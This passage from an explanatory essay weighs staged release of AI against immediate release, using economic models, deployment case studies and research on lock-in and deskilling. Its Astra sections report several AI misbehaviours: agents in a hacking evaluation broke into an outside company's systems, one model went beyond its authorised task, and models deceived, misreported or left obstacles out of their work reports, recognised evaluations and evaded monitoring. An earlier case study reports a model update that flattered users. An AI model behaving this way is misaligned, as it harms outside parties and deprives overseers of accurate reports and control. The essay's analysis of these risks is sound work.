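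Gans then adds lab learning to his own model, which isolates the cause of his disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman. If adoption is irreversible, an optimistic government should again delay. If it is reversible, learning does not change how much to adopt in the first period. Similarly, in the invented example, a pilot is useful only if some of the knowledge has to come from use. If time alone revealed the truth, the government could skip the pilot and wait, which would be worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and would beat both the pilot and full release whenever *r* was below two thirds.

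Which assumption is right probably depends on the harm. Gans notes that testing before release is common for drugs and building codes, and works when what is tested behaves the same way in the world as in the laboratory. AI often interacts with people's behaviour, so tests may catch its direct effects but miss those that appear once people have adjusted. In schools, for example, AI may make assessment harder and discourage students at first, but give them new ways to learn in the longer term. It would be hard to find out whether the benefits outweigh the harms without using AI in schools. By contrast, before the public has access to a model, evaluators can test whether it will find security flaws.

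### How much can a small pilot reveal?

Even where use is necessary, not everyone needs to use the system. Gans's assumption that information rises in strict proportion to scale simplifies the mathematics but undervalues pilots. If a fault affects one user in a hundred, a trial with a few thousand people will almost certainly find it, even if they are a tiny fraction of the eventual users. In his opinion piece *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans prefers more small-scale experiments to a pause in development. That advice makes most sense if small experiments reveal more than his formula allows.

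In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) let the number of users needed for a pilot to be informative vary. In their model, a pilot with *n* users produces information with probability (*n*/κ)^*a*, where κ is the number of users needed to be certain of learning something and the exponent *a* is below 1. If κ is 5% of the population, a pilot with 10% of the population is sure to be informative. If κ is the whole population, only a full release is sure to be informative.

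Small pilots may be worthwhile even then. In the invented example, when nobody can end harmful use, a one-tenth pilot needs a one-third chance of being informative to be worthwhile. Its chance is 32% with an exponent of one half, which is just too low, and 56% with an exponent of one quarter, which is easily enough. So two people who agree about how likely and how serious the harm is can still disagree about pilots if they expect information to build up at different rates.

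### A limit that moves with the evidence

A regulator usually won't know how much a developer already knows about its system, or how the developer learns more. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a policy that works without this knowledge. They allow for learning both by doing and by waiting, which can interact. For example, a side effect might appear only after many people have used a system for several years, so neither a short mass release nor a long small trial would reveal it.

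In one model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back. The technology is either good or bad for society. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more eager to scale up, either because it gets an outsized share of the gains or because it does not bear all of the harm.

The proposed policy is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator caps the technology's scale at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The cap never falls, but how far it rises depends on what the regulator has learned so far from use and from the passage of time. The firm may choose any scale up to the cap without paying a charge. For example, a regulator might allow a million users this year and ten million next year if no serious harm appears, but keep the limit at a million if it does.

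Their first theorem shows that no policy, including taxes that rise with scale, guarantees society a better worst-case result than the speed limit across all the ways the firm might learn and all the degrees of excess enthusiasm that the model allows. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't do better than the path it would have chosen itself, so no policy can guarantee more than that. The speed limit never does worse than that path. The firm may stay below the cap because it has learned something bad or wants to wait for more information, but since it is keener than society, any reason strong enough to hold it back is also good enough for society.

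A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never has reason to abandon it partway through. Under the second theorem, if there is a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that is both robust and time-consistent. If the regulator also paid the firm a bonus for reaching the cap, for example, the policy might still offer the same worst-case guarantee, but the regulator would later want to cancel the bonus so that a firm that had received bad news would be more willing to stop early. Time-consistency matters because governments often can't bind themselves to a policy for years.

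Neither theorem determines how high the cap should be. In the invented example, if nobody can end harmful use and the choice is between a one-tenth pilot and a full release, the first-period cap is one tenth when the pilot reveals the truth. When the pilot reveals nothing, full release is allowed from the first day. Koh and Sanguanmoo's result is therefore compatible with either the caution of Acemoglu and Lensman or the speed that Gans favours, depending on what the regulator expects to learn and how. The result also concerns the worst case, and another policy might do better on average.

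Koh and Sanguanmoo add that slowing down can give people time not only to learn about the harm but also to reduce it, for example through safety research or new laws. Their theorems still hold if a bad technology can become a good one over time, as long as this is no easier at larger scales. The adaptation argument for gradual release therefore fits the same framework. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

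### Rivals, scale and politics

All four models have a single planner or regulator with authority over the whole technology. If a rival state releases the same system, a country that delays may lose the benefits without avoiding the harm. This is a serious problem for hacking tools, which work across borders, but less so for harm to pupils' learning, which mostly stays in the schools that use the system. In the schools case, a country that waits can also learn from its rival's experience. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Lian and Schaab (2026) on how international competition affects governments' incentives to regulate AI.

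The models are also poorly suited to harm that appears only at scale. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the disaster is equally likely whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. In Gans's, each unit of use does the same damage. But an AI trading system might be harmless when ten firms use it and cause a market crash when ten thousand do. A pilot with ten firms would then go well and give the false assurance that worried some of the experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues.

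Full release beats an uninformative pilot in the invented example only because the system is worth releasing at the original odds. If the chance of harm were 30% and nobody could end harmful use, a full release would lose 4 over the two periods, and the best choice would be not to release the system. The example also treats a loss of 30 as three times as bad as a loss of 10. Acemoglu and Lensman make the same simplification, but cite work by the economist Charles Jones showing that attitudes to risk can greatly change the answer when possible losses are extreme.

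Political resistance to withdrawal may be the most important omission for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman use a fixed probability that a sector can't switch back, and Gans says that he, like them, does not model why adoption is irreversible. In practice, the chance of ending a deployment is likely to fall as more people rely on it, so success in ending pilots is poor evidence that a government could end a full release. Suppose a government has ended nine out of ten harmful pilots and assumes the same odds at full scale. By the formulas above, it will value a full release at 9.4 and a pilot at 8.14, and will choose the full release. If its real chance of ending use at full scale is only one half, that release is worth 7.

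## What have staged releases caught, and what have they missed?

In the economic models, a limited release is worthwhile only if it reveals something in time for people to act on it. AI developers have been releasing models in stages since 2019, and their experience gives some idea of what they learned from the early stages, whether it changed what they did next, and whether they could have learned it from testing alone.

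### GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It held back the larger ones because it feared people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abusive posts on social media. It then published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and one with 1.5 billion in November.

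In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI reported that it had found minimal evidence of misuse, and gave this as one reason for its confidence in publishing the two largest versions of the model. It had also learned from people's beneficial uses of the model and from its research partners.

Only some of this knowledge required a public release. Researchers at Cornell needed only private access to the model to find that synthetic text can convince people. But nobody can observe how criminals use a model until criminals have it. Even so, the finding on misuse was weak evidence. People who misuse a model have good reason to hide it, and a lack of misuse of the May version is a poor guide to how people would use a model four times as large.

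Holding the model back also gave less protection as the months passed. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. By November, language models larger than GPT-2 had come out, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give other developers a test case of a complete staged release. Its findings during the release seem to have confirmed its plan rather than changed it.

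OpenAI and Miles Brundage later disagreed about whether the company's caution over GPT-2 had come from a belief in a sudden leap to AGI. Brundage accused OpenAI of "rewriting the history" of its approach to deployment, according to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead criticizes the company for 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. The events of 2019 mostly support him, since OpenAI released larger versions one at a time and studied each, which is close to what it now calls iterative deployment. But MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI adopted the staged release only in May, as a revision of its decision to withhold the full code. If that is correct, Brundage is not entirely right. Some researchers had dismissed the decision to withhold the code as a publicity stunt.

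GPT-2 did little visible harm, but that doesn't settle whether the caution over its release was justified. Holding back a model with a one in ten chance of causing serious harm can be the right decision, even though it will look unnecessary nine times out of ten.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the new version was too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began a rollback on 28 April. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reported that the chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the next day that the rollback was complete for free users and still under way for paying ones.

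GPT-4o's sycophancy is the clearest case of public use revealing a fault. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that users noticed the flattery almost at once. OpenAI changed its procedures as well as the model in response. According to the Marketing AI Institute, the company promised to treat sycophancy as a reason to block a launch and to improve its evaluations before deployment. It also planned to let more users try models and comment on them before release.

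These remedies would make little sense if only a full release could reveal the problem. A trial with a few thousand users would almost certainly have revealed a fault that people noticed within days in ordinary conversation. Instead, OpenAI updated a product that had 500 million weekly users, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update reached half of them and led one in 100,000 of those to do something rash, that would be 2,500 people in a few days, so even a quick rollback may come too late for some users.

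The rollback was quick because OpenAI hosted the model and still had an earlier version. That earlier version would not have helped if people had been running their own copies. Retiring GPT-4o altogether was much harder. The fault was also unusually easy to see. OpenAI also worried about emotional over-reliance, which could have gone unnoticed for much longer because no single conversation would reveal it.

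### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to a small group of partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* that Mythos is a general-purpose model, but that Anthropic thought it so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI*.

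Anthropic set up Project Glasswing after recognising what Mythos could do, so it did not need a staged release to discover this danger. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages partly to find out whether it was dangerous, whereas Anthropic wanted to give defenders time for repairs. Project Glasswing is therefore an attempt to create the adaptation buffer that Toner describes, and its success depends on how many flaws people fix rather than how many they find.

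The buffer may well have been too short. Piracy Monitor's *AI Platforms* quotes a statement from Anthropic that defending the world's cyber infrastructure "might take years", while frontier AI was likely to advance substantially within a few months.

In Project Glasswing, the developer chose the partners itself. Most of the named partners are large companies, and a programme built around them may miss problems that affect small software projects or hospitals. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. This would reveal a wider range of uses, and auditors would worry less about losing access if they published unflattering results.

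Anthropic announced no plans for a commercial release of Mythos Preview, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. In November, it was still restricting access to the later Mythos 5.2. So far, restricted access to the strongest cyber abilities has looked more like a lasting arrangement than a stage towards full release.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September 2026. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published two days before the launch, reported that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had learned this from benchmarks and expert assessments, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while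 it strengthened its protections.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to organisations in Daybreak, its programme for security work. *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reported that by the next day OpenAI was already extending access to business customers and to subscribers on its $100 and $200 plans. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) had described the first stage as a chance for businesses to address vulnerabilities, but they could hardly have fixed much in a day, and OpenAI couldn't have learned much either.

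Even this short wait angered paying customers. Altman apologised for the "messy" launch (Free Press Journal, *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*). OpenAI promised subscribers an extra reset of their usage limits for each day they went without the model (Infobae, *Sam Altman se disculpó por el lanzamiento “caótico” de GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Compensating customers for each day of delay gives a company a direct financial reason to keep its stages short.

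OpenAI was more cautious with Astra's most dangerous functions. Ordinary users could ask the model to review code and apply patches, but it would refuse to write a demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions first, and OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later. Restricting functions this way protects the public for longer than making some subscribers wait a few days.

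It also lets OpenAI learn from ordinary use. The company expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first, including work unrelated to security, and planned to adjust them. Developers can estimate in advance how often this will happen, but customers do many things that testers don't think of.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, before Astra's release, AI agents taking part in an OpenAI evaluation of its models' hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the intrusion a week after it happened. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun releasing to the public that month, and on an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

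The harm came from testing and fell on an outside company, which is strong evidence against relying on staged release alone. The economic models assume that harm grows with the number of users, which implies that a system with no users causes none. That assumption fails for a model that can reach other people's computers while its developer is still testing it.

Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the intrusion. If so, the models were more dangerous to outsiders during testing than in public use. Evaluators often switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do, so a model may be most dangerous before the first stage of its release.

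OpenAI learned from the incident and applied the lesson in preparing Astra. It paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, isolated its testing environments better and monitored its agents more closely. It also used the hardest tasks from the evaluation to build a new test of whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging but not conclusive, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as highly aware of when it was being evaluated.

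### GPT-6.1 Astra and what followed

Internal tests also led OpenAI to cancel the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model was less inclined than its predecessor to give up on hard tasks, but it was more deceptive and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that the model tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

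In this case, testing did what advocates of iterative deployment often expect public use to do, without exposing customers to the risk. But testing can draw on experience with models in use. OpenAI could compare GPT-6.1 with models it had already deployed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company also replayed more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its programming tool, to look for signs of misbehaviour.

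Bloomberg reported that OpenAI later paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it after cutting off the models' internet access. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that this time subscribers to several paid plans had access on the first day. A version for everyday chat followed a week later, also for paying customers first.

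OpenAI narrowed access to the dangerous functions, though. It tightened the default limits on cybersecurity, accepting that this would hamper some legitimate research, and planned to offer the version with fewer refusals only to a smaller, separately approved group. Its tests had shown that the new models were better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra and, at first, easier to prompt into breaking their rules.

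In testing, both new models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave obstacles they had met out of reports on their work. This resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1, although OpenAI may not have measured it the same way. OpenAI also said the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Its decision to go ahead shows that finding a fault in testing doesn't necessarily stop a release, because the developer still has to decide how much of the fault to accept.

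Tests may also become less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading some kinds of monitoring. If models increasingly behave differently when tested, developers will have to learn more from real use, while the damage it could cause also grows.

GPT-6 Cyber, the specialised model that OpenAI gave to selected defenders in November, offers better evidence that restricted access leads to repairs. Researchers used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and its maker, Mozilla, has begun releasing fixes, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. They also used it to develop working exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. How long these flaws take to fix will give some indication of how long a restricted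 stage needs to last.

### The gap between internal and public models

When a company holds models back, the increase in capability at its next public release depends on how fast its internal models improve in the meantime. Suppose a company's best internal model gains 5 points a month on a 100-point test. Monthly releases would give the public increases of 5 points, while waiting six months would produce a single increase of 30. If the internal models sped up the company's research, raising the gain to 8 points a month, the increase after six months would be 48.

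The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra may be a small example of a skipped release leading to a larger jump in capability. Users of the most powerful model went directly from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. In one of OpenAI's tests, which used recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6 Astra took control in 31.5% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra in 53.5%. But the security firm Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra, so the jump may be smaller than that test suggests. Safeguards also keep most users from using this ability.

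Whether the gap between the internal and public models widens depends on what the developer does while it waits. If it stops training as well as releasing, the internal model does not improve, and the eventual jump in what the public can use does not grow. OpenAI did some of this in August, when it paused training and held back larger runs. If the developer restricts only one function, as with Astra's cyber tools, the public can still get used to the rest of the model, and the gap is limited to that function. The risk is greatest when a company withholds a whole model and uses it to build the next one.

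That risk became more serious with GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model OpenAI has released that reaches its High level for AI self-improvement, which means it can contribute substantially to AI research. Before its staff used the model more widely, OpenAI checked the model's behaviour and built Control Room, a system that monitors its tasks and can stop them. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's warning that a research model could alter test results or give misleading accounts of experiments. If nobody noticed, this could weaken the safety measures for later models. A staged public release can't catch such a problem early, because the problem starts before the public has access.

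A wide gap also makes public experience a poorer guide, because teachers and legislators will prepare for the models they can see, which may be well behind those the company uses internally. Access can also differ among customers. In mid-September, users of ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans still had no access to Astra, according to Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you*.

### Judging the record without a controlled comparison

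No controlled study has compared staged and immediate release. Comparing past releases would be misleading because developers are most likely to restrict the models they consider most dangerous, so staged releases could have worse outcomes than immediate ones even if staging always helped. Most of the evidence comes from developers, who decide what to disclose and have an interest in showing that their policies work.

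The order of events still supports some conclusions. A stage can inform the next only if someone studies its results before the next begins. This counts against Astra's one-day first stage and in favour of the roughly three-month intervals between versions of GPT-2. The cases also fit Gans's distinction between direct effects and those that depend on how people behave. Tests revealed the hacking skills of Mythos and Astra before customers had either model, but the problem with the GPT-4o update emerged only in conversations with real users.

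There is much less evidence on slow effects, such as students learning less or workers losing skills. None of these releases had a stage designed to measure such effects. Staged release may be able to catch them, but developers have barely tried to use it that way.

Developers could test part of the argument for staged release by giving a new version to a random half of eligible users for three months and comparing the two groups. This would work for harms to individual users, such as emotional over-reliance. The comparison would be much less useful for studying hacking, where one malicious user can harm millions of people who have never used the model, or labour markets, where one group's use affects the other group's jobs.

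## How does a deployed system become hard to withdraw?

The chance of ending a deployment, which the economic models treat as fixed, can fall for several reasons. A technology may become more useful as others adopt it, its users may lose skills or never learn them, and those who benefit from it may organise to defend it. Researchers have measured some of these effects, but often for technologies other than AI or over short periods.

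### How early adopters influence later ones

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a property economists call increasing returns. In a simple example, two equally large groups of adopters, R and S, choose between technologies A and B. Before anyone has adopted either, members of R value A at 10 and B at 8, and members of S value A at 8 and B at 10. Each adoption of a technology then adds 0.1 to its value for everybody, perhaps because more users attract more compatible software. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses once.

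At first, members of R choose A and members of S choose B. To a member of S, B is worth 10 plus 0.1 for each of its users, and A is worth 8 plus 0.1 for each of its users. Once A leads by more than 20 adopters, it is worth more than B even to members of S. From then on both groups choose A, and its lead can only grow. If B gains a large enough lead instead, both groups choose B.

The lead goes up or down by one at random until one side wins, like the winnings of a gambler who bets a coin at a time. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* uses the standard mathematics of the gambler's ruin problem. In the example, the market takes 441 adopters on average to lock in, and a technology ahead by 10 has a 74% chance of winning. If each adopter made a technology less attractive, for instance by slowing a shared service, neither technology could lock in the market, because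 a lead would push later adopters towards the other one.

The technology that most people end up using may not be the best one. Suppose A has 300 users and B has 100 when an improvement makes B worth 10 more to everyone. The next member of S still chooses A, because A is worth 38 to them and the improved B is worth 30. Nobody already using A would gain by switching alone either. Yet everyone would be better off if all 400 people used B, which would then be worth 60 to members of S and 58 to members of R, compared with 48 and 50 if they all used A.

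Correcting the outcome also becomes more expensive over time. A government would have to pay the next member of S a subsidy of 1 to choose the original version of B when A leads by 30, and 98 when A leads by 1,000. This fits Arthur's conclusion that standard taxes and subsidies can't easily change a technological path once the economy has locked into it. He adds that expectations can make lock-in more likely, since people who expect others to choose A have another reason to choose it themselves.

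In the case of withdrawal, A can stand for working with AI and B for working without it. Working without AI may become less attractive as others give it up, because there are fewer colleagues to learn from and fewer places to ask for help. There is some evidence of this in programming. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) cites research which found that the spread of ChatGPT reduced the use of Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer each other's questions. But Arthur's model shows only that lock-in can happen. How often it has trapped real markets in a worse technology is disputed, and the QWERTY keyboard is the most famous example in that dispute.

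### The cost of leaving

Arthur's adopters never reconsider their choice. People who already use a system can, but they face a switching cost, which is the money, time, retraining and lost output involved in moving to something else. If a firm earns 100 a year with its present software and could earn 110 with another product, a switching cost of 40 takes four years to recover. A firm that expects both products to be obsolete in three years will stay where it is, even if it knows the other is better.

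Switching from one AI model to another may be fairly cheap, since a firm can often send similar requests to a different supplier. Competition between suppliers therefore protects a firm if one model disappears, but much less if a government withdraws them all. The cost to the firm then depends largely on whether its staff can still do the work and how much output it loses in the meantime.

### Lost skill

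The most widely discussed evidence of skill loss at work comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics who were looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The clinics used it on some days but not others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

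Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Every doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall.

However, a change in the patients or in the clinics' workload might explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, and they note that the later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. But they had no data on how long doctors spent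 inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that inspection time could significantly affect detection, and busier doctors may well have worked faster.

Other results from the same study also raise doubts. The average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls this hard to reconcile with real skill loss. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had previously achieved without it. The later patients could simply have had fewer adenomas, but the doctors could also have become less attentive in general.

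A Norwegian trial came closer to testing a real withdrawal. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Among less experienced doctors, the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Neither group's share after the removal differed significantly from its share at the start.

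The trial does not rule out skill loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the study, so ordinary improvement may have hidden some loss. Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation for the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Working alongside AI may make doctors less attentive when they work without it, and this effect may fade once they no longer use AI at all. If so, doctors at a hospital that withdrew its AI would be less attentive only for a time.

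Neither study randomly assigned doctors to use AI or not. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

Randomised experiments provide clearer evidence on a narrower question, whether people do worse on their own after using AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 354 people in the United States and randomly gave some of them access to GPT-5 for 12 fraction problems. The researchers then removed the model without warning and gave everyone the same three further problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the control group, and skipped 20%, compared with 11%.

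Part of this gap may have arisen because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed weak participants from the control group, but weak participants with AI could get the answers from the model and stay in. In a second experiment with 667 people, the researchers based exclusions on a test taken beforehand. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. This difference was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

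How people use the model seems to affect how well they do later. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. The participants chose how to use the model, so this comparison alone can't show cause and effect. But *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a randomised study of high-school mathematics that found a similar pattern. Students with unrestricted AI did better during practice but worse afterwards without it, while a tutor designed to guide students largely avoided this harm.

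These experiments measure missed practice more than the loss of an existing skill. Liu and colleagues' control group had just worked through a set of similar problems alone, and the AI group had not. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and participants' pay did not depend on their answers. Years of similar use at work would plausibly do more damage, especially if firms stopped training newcomers to work without AI, but this is an inference.

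A firm may also find it hard to judge how well its staff would cope without the system. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, while those who had not asked solved 3.86. Weaker participants may have been more likely to ask, which could explain the difference. People's scores with AI also overestimated how well they did alone afterwards, so a manager who looked only at assisted work would be too optimistic about a withdrawal.

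### Italy's month without ChatGPT

In early April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban late that month, after OpenAI responded. Because the ban was sudden and applied in only one country, economists could compare people in Italy with similar people elsewhere.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used data on more than 8,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Developers who listed an employer or other organisation normally had about a 2.4% chance of publishing a new version of a program on a given day. That chance fell by roughly half in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. Broader measures of output showed no significant change.

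Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with their 2024 one, which covers more than 36,000 users and reaches a different conclusion. They compared four working days before and after Italy's ChatGPT ban and found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, although developers in Italy resolved fewer reported problems in their code. Less experienced developers did better at first. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving novices faulty code that they could not easily check, but they can't rule out that it had simply been distracting them.

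*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, reports an immediate 8.7% fall in developers' productivity, so even the direction of the effect on developers remains uncertain.

Evasion of the ban makes the results harder to interpret. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped after the ban, as did use of the anonymity network Tor. Many employers forbid such tools on work devices, so evasion may have been more common on private ones. Other AI coding tools, such as GitHub Copilot, also remained available. The studies therefore measure the effect of making one product harder to reach, which is probably smaller than the effect of losing AI altogether. Evasion also limits withdrawal itself, because people can keep using a service after a government orders it withdrawn.

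The effect on financial analysts seems clearer. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, found that during the ban analysts in Italy used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. In an earlier working paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, they also found a wider gap between the buying and selling prices of Italian shares.

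According to the asset manager Mirova's summary of the same working paper, shares in Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7% during the ban. (The identical productivity figure in *Beyond Code* is a coincidence.) A month of lost output can't by itself explain a gap this large. If a company's shares are worth 15 years of its profits, losing a month's profit should lower their value by about 0.6%. If the estimate is right, investors probably feared a longer ban or further restrictions. The estimate is therefore better evidence of what investors expected from AI than of how much firms already depended on it.

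ChatGPT was only about four months old when Italy banned it, so few organisations could have reorganised their work around it. A similar ban would probably be much more disruptive now, but studies of the Italian ban can't show how much more.

### Expectations

People may resist the withdrawal of a system even when they could stop using it with little trouble or expense, because they judge the withdrawal against what they already have. One reason is loss aversion, the term psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used for how people tend to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. A common estimate is about twice as much. Status quo bias is the broader tendency to prefer an existing arrangement because it exists.

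Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), for example, surveyed two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. They asked both groups to rank six combinations of reliability and price, including the one they already had. About 60% of the customers with the reliable supply ranked their own combination first, as did about 58% of those with the unreliable supply. Fewer than 6% of either group preferred the other group's.

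Loss aversion can lead people to keep an AI system that they would have rejected before it was introduced. Suppose a system brings its users a benefit of 10 and a harm of 15, and they weigh losses twice as heavily as gains. Before its introduction, they would compare a gain of 10 with a loss that feels like 30, and reject it. Once they are used to it, withdrawal means losing the benefit, which feels like 20, to avoid a harm of 15, so they will want to keep it. A developer who releases a product before people have formed a view of it may therefore gain a lasting advantage.

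Some of this resistance is reasonable, since a user may prefer a tool whose faults she knows to one whose faults she would have to discover. The protests when OpenAI retired GPT-4o also involved emotional attachment, which is more specific than a general dislike of losses. The claim that loss aversion will make most AI systems harder to withdraw is an inference from other fields.

### Using a product and wishing it away

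A system can be widely used even if its users don't want to keep it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) studied TikTok and Instagram in experiments where college students made choices with real money at stake. The usual measure of a platform's value is how much each person would need to be paid to give it up while others kept using it, and by that measure both platforms made students better off. But part of that value reflected how unpleasant it is to be the only one to leave. When the researchers included the harm to non-users, they found that the platforms made students worse off. They also found that some active users would have preferred the platform not to exist.

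An invented example shows how both results can be true. A student's well-being is 2 if everyone uses a platform, −10 if everyone but her uses it, and 5 if nobody does. She would demand at least 12 to be the only one to leave, which makes the platform look very valuable. Yet she would pay up to 3 for everybody, herself included, to lose access.

A collective trap can produce the same rise in use as Arthur's mechanism, but it makes life worse for people who stay out, whereas in his model each new adopter makes the product better for the others. AI could create such a trap in job applications, where a candidate who writes her own letter may lose out to candidates who use AI to send 200 polished ones, even if all of them would be happier with fewer letters. Extending the finding from social media to AI is speculative, but the possibility matters for withdrawal.

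People in a trap are unlikely to leave alone, so a developer or regulator who waits for use to decline may wait a long time. But a withdrawal that applies to everyone may be more popular than usage figures suggest. To find out, a government would have to ask people both whether they would give up the system alone and whether they would give it up if everyone else did too.

### How dependence becomes political

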